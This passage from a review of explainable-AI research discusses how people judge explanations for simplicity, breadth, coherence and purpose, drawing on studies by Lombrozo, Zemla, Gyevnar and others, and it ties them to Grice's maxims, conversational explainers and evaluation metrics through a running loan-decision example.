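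Lombrozo's participants took the frequencies into account, but they needed disproportionate evidence before they gave up the simpler explanation. Psychologists who later summarised the results concluded that people switch to the more complex explanation only when it is four times as likely as the simpler one. In the example, where the odds favour the pair of diseases by four to one, people would therefore only just be ready to accept it. Participants who chose an unlikely single disease also overestimated how common it had been.

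When Lombrozo told participants outright that the pair of diseases was more likely, they chose the pair over the single disease. This suggests that people rely on simplicity when they would otherwise have to do a calculation, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found evidence for this in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*. They asked 233 adults to rate explanations like those for Treda's symptoms and to estimate the probabilities involved. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the single disease an average prior of 33 and the pair 23. They rated the single disease about 36 points higher as an explanation, and 27 points of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for people's own estimates. When the researchers supplied the probabilities in a second study, simplicity had less effect on how probable people thought an explanation was, but about the same effect on how satisfying they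 found it. So people also seem to like simple explanations for reasons unrelated to probability.

Part of the bias may come from people ignoring what an explanation rules out. "Treda has only the single disease" also means that Treda does not have the other two. With the priors in the example, the probability of this explanation is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064. The probability of the pair without the single disease is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.0396, which makes it about six times as likely rather than four times.

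The difference can even reverse the answer when causes are common. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, consider three independent causes that are each present 80% of the time:

| | One cause | Two causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting only the causes that are present | 80% | 64% |
| Also counting the causes that are absent | 3.2% | 12.8% |

In three studies with 982 participants, people tended to reason as in the first row, even though the explanations they compared stated which causes were absent. They did so less when the effects could not occur without those absences, or when the researchers described an absence as itself a cause.

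### Which causes people count

"Fewer causes" is also ambiguous, because it can mean fewer causes in total or fewer unexplained causes. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite, both caused by depression. This explanation has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. Without the depression, it has two causes, both unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reports four experiments in which people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, called root causes, and not the total number.

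For a machine, the explanation with the fewest root causes may not be available. Suppose the refused loan applicant lost a well-paid job a few years ago, missed two payments while unemployed, and has now spent three years in a job that pays 40,000. A loan officer could explain the refusal with "because you lost your job", which has a single root cause, accounts for all three inputs and is coherent. But the bank's model has no information about the lost job, and would have refused anyone with the same three numbers, whatever had caused them. The loan officer's explanation is simple, broad and coherent, but it leaves out how the system made its decision.

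### Ratings of real explanations

The diseases on Zorg are much simpler than most things people want explained. For evidence on how virtues affect people's views of explanations, Zukerman points to experiments that Jeffrey Zemla and three colleagues published in 2017. They took 24 answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", an internet forum where people ask for simple answers to hard questions. The answers covered eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. Each of 235 participants read one answer and rated first how good it was, then 20 other attributes. The researchers also drew a diagram of the causes in each answer and counted those with no further cause behind them.

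The table shows how strongly some of these properties correlated with the average quality rating. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and a negative correlation means that ratings tended to fall as the property increased.

| Property | Correlation with quality |
| --- | --- |
| The parts fit together | .82 |
| It is well articulated | .79 |
| It has gaps | −.65 |
| Number of root causes | .64 |
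| Number of words | .60 |
| It seems complex | .49 |
| It fits what the reader already knows | .47 |

The researchers expected people to prefer simpler explanations but found the opposite. Coherence did well, mainly in the sense that an explanation's parts fit together. Once the researchers allowed for that, agreement with what readers already knew no longer made a significant difference. This weakens the idea that an explanation should above all match the recipient's existing beliefs. Good writing did almost as well as coherence, although a well-written explanation is no more likely to be true.

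These figures cannot show what caused the high ratings, because there were only 24 explanations and they differed in many ways at once. Participants also rated quality first, so liking an explanation may have led them to rate it highly on everything else.

In a second experiment, Zemla and colleagues controlled the number of causes directly. For each of six questions, they wrote two explanations with different causes, then combined them into a third. One question was why China's population was growing despite the one-child policy. One explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt, and the other was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the combined explanations higher on average than the separate ones. The combined explanation scored significantly higher than the two separate ones taken together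 on all six questions, but significantly higher than the higher-rated of the two on only three.

The combined versions were also about twice as long, and participants rated them as more detailed. People may have been rewarding effort or information rather than the number of causes. A version that joined two passages of irrelevant detail about a single cause would have been a useful comparison.

People also did not seem to check whether the additional causes were true. They read in one explanation that China's population was growing partly because of a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people who aren't asked to judge whether a cause is true may assume that it is. If so, a company could make its explanation of a machine's decision more popular by adding causes that had nothing to do with it.

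### Attempts to reconcile the results

Zemla and colleagues think the two kinds of experiment gave people different tasks. Lombrozo's participants had to work out which diseases an alien had, while the forum readers judged a whole account of why something happened and may have wanted enough causes to make the event seem inevitable.

Adding a cause has opposite effects on these two tasks. Suppose two independent causes are each present half the time, and each produces an event 60% of the time when present. If only one is present, the chance of the event is 60%. If both are present, it rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. But the chance that both are present is only 25%, compared with 50% for a particular one. The longer explanation makes the event less surprising but is less likely to be true. On Zorg, the diseases always cause their symptoms, so a second disease could not make the symptoms any more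 certain.

In the loan example, an explanation must include all three inputs to show that refusal was inevitable. "Because you missed two payments" leaves approval possible, since the bank accepts some people with that record. Adding the income of 40,000 leaves approval possible only for applicants with 16 or more years in the job. Adding the applicant's three years in the job makes refusal certain. An applicant who wants to see that refusal was inevitable therefore has a reason to prefer the full list, even though Miller's account of selection favours one or two causes.

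*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, supports the view that people's preference for simple explanations depends on the task. The preference was strongest when people chose between one cause and two to explain two independent effects, as in the Zorg example. It was modest when two causes were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and people preferred the complex explanation in a third arrangement of causes.

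Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose instead that people think an explanation should be as complex as the event it explains. They report support from four studies, in which participants read about events and then predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote their own explanations, or evaluated ones they were given. This fits Zemla and colleagues' finding that participants expected a good answer to contain several causes before they read it.

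It is harder to apply to machines, because a decision may be much simpler or more complex than the system that made it. A refused loan looks simple. If people match the explanation to the refusal, they will want a simple one whether the bank used the three-input formula or a neural network with millions of numbers. Designers could try to correct this by telling people how complicated the model is, but the four studies do not show whether that would change what people want.

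A preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, questions whether people were responding to the number of causes at all. In its experiments, the preference for the simpler explanation disappeared when the complex one was described more accessibly, or after people had seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. People may therefore prefer explanations that are easy to process, which usually have fewer causes. The preprint also reports that mathematical errors led people to overestimate the prior probability of complex explanations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had found higher estimates for simple ones, and this conflict is unresolved.

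If ease of processing is what matters, a designer may not need to remove causes from an explanation. Better wording or a little practice could make an explanation that cites all three inputs to the loan decision as acceptable as one that cites a single input. The same changes would also make a false explanation easier to accept.

### How AI researchers measure simplicity and coherence

A computer needs a numerical measure of simplicity to optimise an explanation for it. Common measures are length and sparsity. An explanation is sparse if it uses only a few of the available features, as "Because you missed two payments" does.

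But a short explanation can be hard to use. In an influential 2019 study, Isaac Lage and colleagues tested explanations written as logical rules, varying the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often variables were repeated. Participants used the rules to predict a system's answer, check a suggested answer, and decide whether a change in the input would make a difference. New concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did. For example, a bank could shorten its explanation to "you are in risk band C", but the applicant would then have to learn what puts someone in that band.

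A recent system measures simplicity and coherence for pictures. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, explain image classifiers with line drawings. The usual alternative is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced the prediction but may not show why they mattered. Their program starts with lines from the photograph and adjusts the drawing to make this sum as small as possible:

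−cos(s, x) − a · cos(s, y) + b · κ

- s, x and y are lists of numbers that represent the drawing, the photograph and the predicted label. They come from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way so that a program can compare them.
- cos measures how similar two of these lists are.
- κ measures how sharply the lines curve.
- a and b set how much the second and third terms count.

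The first two terms stand for coherence and the third for simplicity, since smooth lines make a simpler drawing. To check the results, Zhang and colleagues also measured visual complexity, for example by how much detail remains when a program compresses the image. In tests, people interpreted facial expressions faster with these drawings than with saliency maps or simple drawings, and the drawings helped lay people diagnose skin lesions.

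These tests favour the method as a whole, but the drawings differed from saliency maps in simplicity, coherence and the kind of picture, so the results can't be credited to any one virtue. The second term also has a drawback, since it makes the drawing of a frightened face look more surprised if the classifier mistakes fear for surprise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing process goes beyond what the original model computed.

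Researchers have tested breadth less often. Zukerman names only two studies of explanations that tell people how widely a model's reasoning applies. In the more recent one, Sameen Maruf and colleagues explained a model that judges cars. In one kind of explanation, they wrote that a car was acceptable because it had four doors and a large boot, and that the model accepted 70 of 80 cars with those features. In another, they addressed what people might find surprising about the prediction, such as an apparently important feature that had no effect. People liked the two about equally and gave them largely similar ratings for completeness, helpfulness and other qualities. The broader explanations did about as well as a type that researchers already recommend, but the comparison does not show that breadth itself helped.

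Requiring coherence with people's beliefs brings back the problem that an explanation can match what the reader thinks without matching the system. Zukerman avoids this by counting an explanation as coherent if it states that the model contradicts accepted knowledge. For example, if a programming error made the loan model add points for missed payments, the bank could say "the model treated your missed payments as an advantage, which is probably a mistake". The requirement then applies to the explanation's claims about the world, so an explanation can meet it even when the model is wrong.

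### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the virtues differently, because they often have to choose between hypotheses about the inner workings of the same neural network. In one case, two teams gave contradictory explanations of how a network performed a mathematical task, and both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose an Explanatory Virtues Framework for such choices. They take the virtues from philosophy of science and count a property as a virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true, regardless of whether people like explanations that have it.

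An explanation must first meet four conditions. It has to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a chain of causes and make predictions that a test could prove wrong. Researchers can then compare the explanations that qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues the most important for this: simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and being hard to vary. The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

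log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. A researcher who adds an exception to cover one awkward result improves the accuracy a little, but the explanation also becomes more complex.

The framework also makes one kind of breadth precise. "Co-explanation" measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than it would if they were unrelated:

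log [ P(all observations) ÷ (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …) ]

Each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one component controls two of a network's outputs, switching both on half the time and both off the other half. The probability that each output is on is 0.5, and the probability that both are on is also 0.5. The ratio is therefore 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If the explanation instead had a separate, unrelated component switching each output on half the time, the probability that both are on would be 0.25, the ratio would be 1, and its logarithm would be 0.

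Simplicity proved the hardest to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the amount of information needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently, as they do for sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

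Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 features and needs 3 of them to describe some activity, while another has 1,000,000 and needs only 2. The second description is sparser but longer, because picking one feature from 1,000 takes about 10 bits and picking one from 1,000,000 takes about 20. Ignoring how strongly each feature is active, the first description takes about 30 bits and the second about 40. Researchers who reward sparsity alone therefore have reason to keep enlarging the dictionary, which can split one useful feature into many narrow ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoided unwanted splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and ensured a unique explanation.

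They used the framework to assess four methods:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering: grouping similar inputs or internal activity | Compresses the data and makes testable predictions | Not causal, and usually not very accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Aim for accuracy and simplicity, and reuse the same features | Can be easy to vary, and some features barely affect the output |
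| Circuit analysis: finding the parts of a network that perform a task | Causal, and testable by changing those parts | Treats circuits separately, with few general principles |
| Compact proofs: using an explanation to prove how well a network performs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger models |

They consider compact proofs a promising approach. The method turns an explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. An explanation rates better if that figure is higher and the proof takes less computation. The loan model shows why understanding shortens a proof. Someone who knows that the score always rises with income can check the applicant's case at 66,000 and conclude that the bank would also approve the applicant at any higher income. Without knowing this, they would have to check each income separately.

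Across the methods, Ayonrinde and Jaburi found that researchers often neglect simplicity, general principles and explanations that cover many phenomena at once. They judged this themselves using a written rubric, and did not test whether explanations with more of the virtues were true more often. Their case that the virtues lead to truth rests on the philosophical literature, and they admit that some virtues conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is also more complicated. They leave researchers to find the best compromise.

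The framework also leaves out some of what lay people value. Good writing was one of the strongest predictors of quality in Zemla and colleagues' first experiment, but it doesn't make a claim about a network true. An explanation could do well in the framework and be unreadable to anyone outside the field. Conversely, "because you lost your job" would fail in the framework as an explanation of the loan model, however simple and coherent it seemed to the applicant, because nothing in the model represents the lost job.

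## Purposes and conversation in explanations of machines

Simplicity, breadth and coherence apply to explanations of anything, from symptoms to population growth. When people explain what somebody did, they usually also mention what that person wanted and believed. If a man walks to the fridge, "he wanted a beer and thought there was one in there" is enough, without any description of how his muscles moved. The psychologist Bertram Malle developed the most complete account of such explanations, and he and Maartje de Graaf use it to claim that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same terms. Other researchers treat explaining as a conversation, in which a good answer depends on who is asking and what they already know.

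### How people explain behaviour

On Malle's account, people first consider whether the behaviour was intentional. If it was not, they cite ordinary causes, such as a wet floor that made someone fall. For intentional behaviour they have three kinds of explanation, illustrated here with the question of why Omar applied for a loan:

- A reason is a belief or desire that the person acted on: he wanted a van and thought the bank would say yes.
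- The causal history of a reason is whatever lies behind it, such as personality or culture: he has always been a risk-taker.
- An enabling factor explains how the person managed to do it: the bank accepts applications by phone.

An explanation by causal history can make someone look less rational, because it leaves out what they were trying to achieve. Wording can also show whether the speaker shares a belief. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. Similarly, a bank employee endorses the verdict by saying "you are a high risk", but not by saying "the model rates you as a high risk".

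People also explain objects in this way. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. Heider later argued that intentional action differs from physical causation because someone with a goal who meets an obstacle will try another way. Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, but iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall.

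Malle's categories fit some machines quite well. Suppose a rescue robot enters a building. "To look for survivors" gives its goal, "because its planner always picks the shortest route" gives a fixed trait, which is similar to a causal history, and "because the door was open" gives an enabling factor. Broekens and colleagues tested similar explanations with programs that engineers had built from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Some explanations gave the action's goal, some gave the condition that made it possible, and some gave the next action in the plan. People preferred the goal when a single action achieved it. For an action in a longer sequence, they also valued being told the next step.

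### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances that people can take towards the same thing. From the mechanical (or physical) stance, a bird flies because of thrust and light bones. From the design stance, people assume that things work as they are meant to, so they explain that the bird flies because wings are for flying. From the intentional stance, people attribute beliefs and desires to the bird and predict that it will do what is reasonable given them.

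A loan applicant who asks why the system refused them could get an answer from any of these stances:

| Stance | Answer | What would make it true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical | Your income, payment record and years in the job give a score of −1.3, and approval needs 0 | The formula |
| Design | The bank uses the system to avoid lending to people who will default, and counts missed payments as a warning | The bank's aims and the way it built the model |
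| Intentional | The system believes you will not repay and wants to protect the bank | Beliefs and desires, which the formula does not have |

The design-stance answer explains why missed payments matter to the bank at all, which the formula cannot do. But it does not explain why the bank refused this applicant and approved a colleague. The bank had the same aim in both cases, so by Lipton's Difference Condition the aim cannot account for the difference.

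### Explaining the behaviour of cars

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain driving. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one car in blue. In one, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, just before a child appears from behind a truck.

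The researchers asked 54 people in the United States to watch seven animations each and write four texts about each one. They classified the texts by the instruction the writer had followed. One instruction was only to describe what the car did. The other three appear below, with paraphrased examples about the car at the crossing and their average quality ratings out of 5:

| Kind of text | Instruction | Well-rated example | Poorly rated example |
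| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose ("teleological") | Explain why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | Explain how the car was influenced to take these actions | Two pedestrians were waiting and the turn was sharp (4.78) | The crossing influenced it a bit (2) |
| Counterfactual | Describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up (4.33) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit someone (2.13) |

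Another 382 people rated the 986 texts of these three kinds. Each person read 13 texts about one animation, and every text received at least five ratings. Raters judged separately how much each text was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, about other road users, and about the road or traffic law. They also judged whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The last three judgements agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

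On average, the purpose and mechanistic texts scored slightly higher than the counterfactual ones, by 0.09 and 0.10 respectively in the researchers' statistical model. Asking writers to describe purposes therefore worked no better than asking them to describe influences. The evidence in favor of purposes comes from how raters perceived the texts. The more a text seemed to be about the car's goals, the higher its quality score and the more people said it helped them judge when to trust the car. This was true whichever instruction the writer had followed, and no other feature predicted the ratings as well. But the same people judged both purpose and quality, so someone who liked a text may have been readier to see a purpose in it.

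The low scores for counterfactual texts seem to conflict with the drink-driving experiments, in which people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people take the intentional stance towards something as complex as a car, and that simple counterfactuals then suit them less. A simpler explanation is that the writers received different instructions. Those writing counterfactual texts had to invent a different scene, and the researchers told them that the car's new actions did not need to be sensible. Raters then judged these texts as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did, although the writers had answered a different question. The researchers asked those writing purpose texts why the car took these actions "over different actions", which is itself a contrastive question, so the study does not show that people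 prefer purposes to contrasts.

Raters also judged that 73% of the 986 texts contained at least two kinds of explanation. Even when people were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38% of their texts contained phrases that the researchers counted as signs of purpose. The most common was "wait to", which is weak evidence of purpose, since a car can wait without wanting anything.

To see whether people explain machines differently from human drivers, the researchers told half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving and told the other half only that it was a "car". The two sets of texts got similar ratings for purpose and quality. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are willing to describe autonomous vehicles in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. This supports de Graaf and Malle on how people write explanations. It is weaker evidence about how people read them,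 because the rating questions called the car self-driving for everyone, so nobody rated a text believing it was about a human driver.

A loan decision may also prompt less talk of purposes than a car does. Cars and Heider's triangles move and avoid things, while a loan system only returns an answer. Applicants might still treat that answer as if it came from a loan officer. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer suggest that people do something similar with social robots. In their account, people know that the robot is a machine but respond to the character it depicts, as an audience does with a ventriloquist's dummy.

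### When a purpose is true of the system

Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that people may not really believe machines have minds. They call the intentional stance a "convenient abstraction", as when someone complains that a laptop won't talk to the printer. Whether a purpose is more than a convenient abstraction depends on the system, and Heider's idea about obstacles suggests a way to find out.

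Some programs store a destination and compare routes that lead there. For such a program, the explanation "It turned left to reach the station" describes part of the computation. If the road is closed, the program will search for another route, and anyone can check this by closing the road in a simulation.

A neural network trained to imitate human drivers may turn left at the same junction without representing a destination. The explanation "to reach the station" may still predict what it does on ordinary days, but could fail when something changes. Such failures matter more when safety is involved. "The car slowed down to protect the pedestrians" implies that it would also slow down for someone crossing away from a painted crossing. If the network has only learned to slow down at painted crossings, a person who believes the explanation could step into the road where the car won't slow down.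 The participants in the driving study couldn't tell these cases apart, because they saw only the car's behaviour and knew nothing about the software.

The loan formula clearly fails the test, because it has no other way to protect the bank and would add up the wrong numbers if the bank's records were wrong. The purpose belongs to the bank. Similarly, Gyevnar and colleagues think that when a credit application is refused, people may reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals as well as the model's features. Saying the purpose is the bank's also fits how people already think about organisations. O'Laughlin and Malle found that people attribute even more intention to groups that act jointly than to individuals.

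The wording also affects whom people hold responsible. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident a company could describe its car's actions in human terms to draw attention away from the designers. A bank does the same when it tells an applicant "the system wanted to be careful." If the bank instead says "we set up the system to count missed payments heavily," it still gives a purpose, but the applicant knows whom to complain to.

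### Grice's maxims as requirements

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out what caused the event and then presents an answer that closes a gap in the other person's knowledge. Much of explainable AI deals only with the first stage, which is often the easier one for a machine, since its designers can inspect the computation. The second stage is a conversation, and Hilton argues that it follows the rules the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation in general. Grice grouped these rules into four maxims, and each can serve as a requirement on a machine explainer:

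| Maxim | Requirement | A loan explanation that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality: say what is true | State only what the model or the bank's records support | "You would probably have defaulted", when the formula gives a score and not a probability |
| Quantity: say enough, and no more | Give what this person needs to reach the right conclusion | "You missed some payments", to someone deciding whether to reapply |
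| Relation: say what is relevant | Answer the question that the person asked | The income needed for approval, to someone who asked which records the bank used |
| Manner: say it clearly | Use familiar words in a sensible order | "Feature 2 contributed −1.6" |

The requirements for a good explanation can conflict. Each condition added for accuracy makes the explanation longer, and a sentence may be clear because it leaves something out. Quality is hard to guarantee when a language model gives the explanation, because it can produce fluent answers that are false.

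A true explanation can also mislead, because listeners assume that the speaker is following Grice's maxims of conversation and draw conclusions from that. If someone asks a friend about the food at a party and hears "it was certainly healthy", they will gather that it tasted bad. Similarly, an applicant given a list of ten factors will assume that all ten mattered.

Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also read irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, giving him higher grades than other participants did if he studied 3 hours and lower grades if he studied 31. Apparently they assumed that the extra facts were there for a reason. When Tetlock and colleagues told participants in a further study that the facts had been picked at random, the effect disappeared.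 An attribution that lists many tiny contributions might therefore make people underestimate the largest one. Telling people that the system lists every input automatically might prevent this, though the experiments did not involve explanations of machines.

### What the explainee already knows

An explainer needs some idea of what the other person knows to judge what is enough and what is relevant. Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George, some about the circumstances, and some about neither. Participants adapted their explanations, choosing unusual factors that they thought the partner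 had not heard about.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this idea into a formal definition. They represent the explainee's knowledge as the set of situations the explainee considers possible, and an explanation rules some of them out. A fact has more explanatory power if learning it does more to raise the probability the explainee assigns to the event being explained.

Suppose an applicant used to work at the bank and knows the formula. They know that their income is 40,000 and they have spent 3 years in the job, but they think the bank is equally likely to have recorded 0, 1 or 2 missed payments. The three possible scores are 0.3, −0.5 and −1.3, so before hearing the decision, the applicant would put the probability of a refusal at 2/3.

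- "Your income is 40,000" leaves the probability at 2/3, because the applicant already knew it. It explains nothing to them.
- "We have recorded two missed payments" raises the probability to 1.

Most applicants, by contrast, know their own record but have never seen the formula, so repeating the record to them rules out nothing. They need to learn how the bank uses it. Halpern and Pearl's definition also covers this case, because it allows explanations that describe the model as well as ones that give the values of its variables.

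A human explainer can usually get some idea of what the other person knows from that person's job, age or way of asking. A machine often has only the question, but it can ask what the person knows, or give a first answer and see how the person responds.

### A second question about the loan

Suppose an applicant asks the bank's chat system why it refused the loan. The system answers that the applicant has missed two payments, while the average applicant has missed none. This is a reasonable answer for someone who compares themselves with a typical customer.

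The applicant then replies that their sister also missed two payments, has been in her job for the same three years, and got a loan from the same bank. The missed payments were a good answer before, but only income can explain why the bank treated the two of them differently. A good answer now is that the bank approves anyone with this record and three years in the job who earns 66,000 or more. The bank can say this without stating the sister's income, although the applicant can work out that she earns at least that much. A system that treated each message as a new request for an explanation would probably have cited the missed payments again.

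Further questions would change the task again. If the applicant asks why missed payments should matter at all, the system has to cite the bank's aims and the records of past customers. If the applicant says that they have never missed a payment, the system has to defend its claim. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar illustrate the difference with the sentence "the water is hot because the central heating is on", which is an explanation for someone who knows that the water is hot but an argument for someone who doubts it. They found that most of the statements people make while explaining back up a claim. Here, the system would need to give the dates and amounts of the two missed payments, and if the bank cannot find them, it should correct its records.

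It is also hard to know when such a conversation is over. People may say they understand when they do not, and repeating what they have just heard is weak evidence that they do. Douglas Walton therefore proposes that the explainer test the other person's understanding with a new question. For example, the chat system could ask whether one missed payment would have been acceptable. An applicant who says yes has misunderstood, since the score would still have been −0.5, and the system can try again. Walton also includes a rule for ending the conversation for practical reasons, because some people would otherwise keep asking for explanations.

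### "Explanatory AI" and what its interviewees wanted

Programs that explain through dialogue are older than language models. Alison Cawsey's EDGE system generated dialogues to explain complex principles, and in 2023 Slack and colleagues presented a system that lets practitioners question a model's predictions in ordinary language. Many such systems choose from a fixed set of prepared responses, so they could easily have no suitable response to a remark about the applicant's sister. Language models can respond to almost any follow-up question.

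*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* proposes design principles for systems that use this ability, under the name "Explanatory AI". Explanatory AI is meant to address why an output makes sense to the person who has to act on it, whereas most explanation methods address how the model reached that output. The proposal draws on research about human explanation and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The researchers also observed the nursing staff during their shifts.

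The nursing staff wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual", and explanations that sounded like a colleague's advice. Some asked for videos of procedures such as applying a bandage, or translations for trainees still learning German. Others wanted help with wording, because untrained staff hesitated to document anything. Staff wanted only the essential point during busy periods but would accept more detail on a quiet evening shift. The observers wrote that too much explanation increased confusion, and that some staff felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even when they did not fully understand the system.

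None of the people quoted said they wanted to know how an algorithm worked. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* takes this as confirmation that technical accounts of a model aim at the wrong kind of understanding, but the quoted remarks are mostly about training, paperwork and care tasks. A nurse who wants help with documentation is in a different position from an applicant who has just been refused a loan and suspects a mistake.

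The resulting list has ten principles in five pairs. In the pair on conversation, explanations should form a coherent narrative and users should be able to ask follow-up questions. Under others, systems should adapt to the user's expertise and language, and show the main point first with details on request. These are close to Grice's maxims of quantity, relation and manner. The list also includes a version of his maxim of quality. A system may leave out minor factors, but it must never give a reason that the model or the source material does not support. A system should normally withhold an explanation it cannot verify, or mark it as unverified.

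The interviews support some of these principles better than others. The nursing staff clearly wanted plain, friendly language, but the case for follow-up questions comes mainly from the AI experts. One called dialogue "simply learned human behavior", and another thought that a loan applicant should be able to ask "why exactly?" These views are sensible, but they are the intuitions of people who know AI well, and Miller and colleagues warned against relying on such intuitions. Some experts also saw risks. One worried that a system would be too accommodating and embellish its answers, and another that it would not know how much the user already understood.

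Nobody has tested the principles on users yet. The researchers drew five mock-ups of apps for nursing staff but did not evaluate them. In the mock-up illustrating dialogue, the system asks a nurse for a patient's exact blood pressure and adds it to a note. The exchange is useful, but the nurse supplies the information and no one asks for an explanation.

The experiments that *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* cites are mostly about the form of explanations. Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2026) found that numerical explanations, such as a measure of certainty, could help people spot errors, while verbal ones made people rely on the AI more. Giving both increased blind trust. Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that easily understood formats led people to infer things the explanation had not conveyed, and that people were often overconfident about these inferences. In the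 experiment with 6,400 decisions described earlier, wording also affected agreement with the AI but not accuracy.

These results give some reason to expect that a fluent conversational system would make people more willing to accept its answers. They do not show whether being able to ask questions helps people predict the system or make better decisions. It might well help in the loan example, where the applicant's second question exposes a gap in the first answer. But an applicant who asks three follow-up questions also gets more facts than one who reads a single sentence. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same facts in one written explanation.

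## Ratings, predictions and decisions as measures of a good explanation

Researchers who ran that comparison would still have to decide what to measure. They could ask people how satisfied they were, test whether people can predict the system's answers, see whether people make better decisions, or compute a score without involving anyone. These measures often give conflicting results. In the blood-alcohol studies, for instance, people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones but did not predict the app's answers significantly better.

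### Evaluating with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluations relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the alternatives into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the loan model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task, or part of it | Loan officers use the explanations to find wrong decisions |
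| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict what the model will decide |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts how many features each explanation uses |

Tests on the real task give the strongest evidence but take up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such tests to use a demanding baseline: how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. Simplified tasks suit more general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. Computed measures are most appropriate once experiments have shown that the property they measure helps people. They may also be the only option when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. By this reasoning, a program's count of features means little until someone has shown that people do better with fewer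 of them.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use computed measures of explanation quality. They sorted the measures into 41 groups, which serve seven aims: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

Take the explanation "the bank refuses people with missed payments and approves everyone else". It uses one of the model's three features, so it does well on parsimony. To measure its fidelity, a program would compare it with the model on a set of applicants. Four of them could be people from earlier examples:

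| Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Model | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 2 | 3 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 60,000 | 0 | 5 | Approves | Approves |
| 80,000 | 2 | 3 | Approves | Refuses |
| 30,000 | 0 | 4 | Refuses | Approves |

The explanation is right about two of the four applicants, so its fidelity is 50%. Testing it on other applicants would give a different figure. Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the explanation or does anything useful with it.

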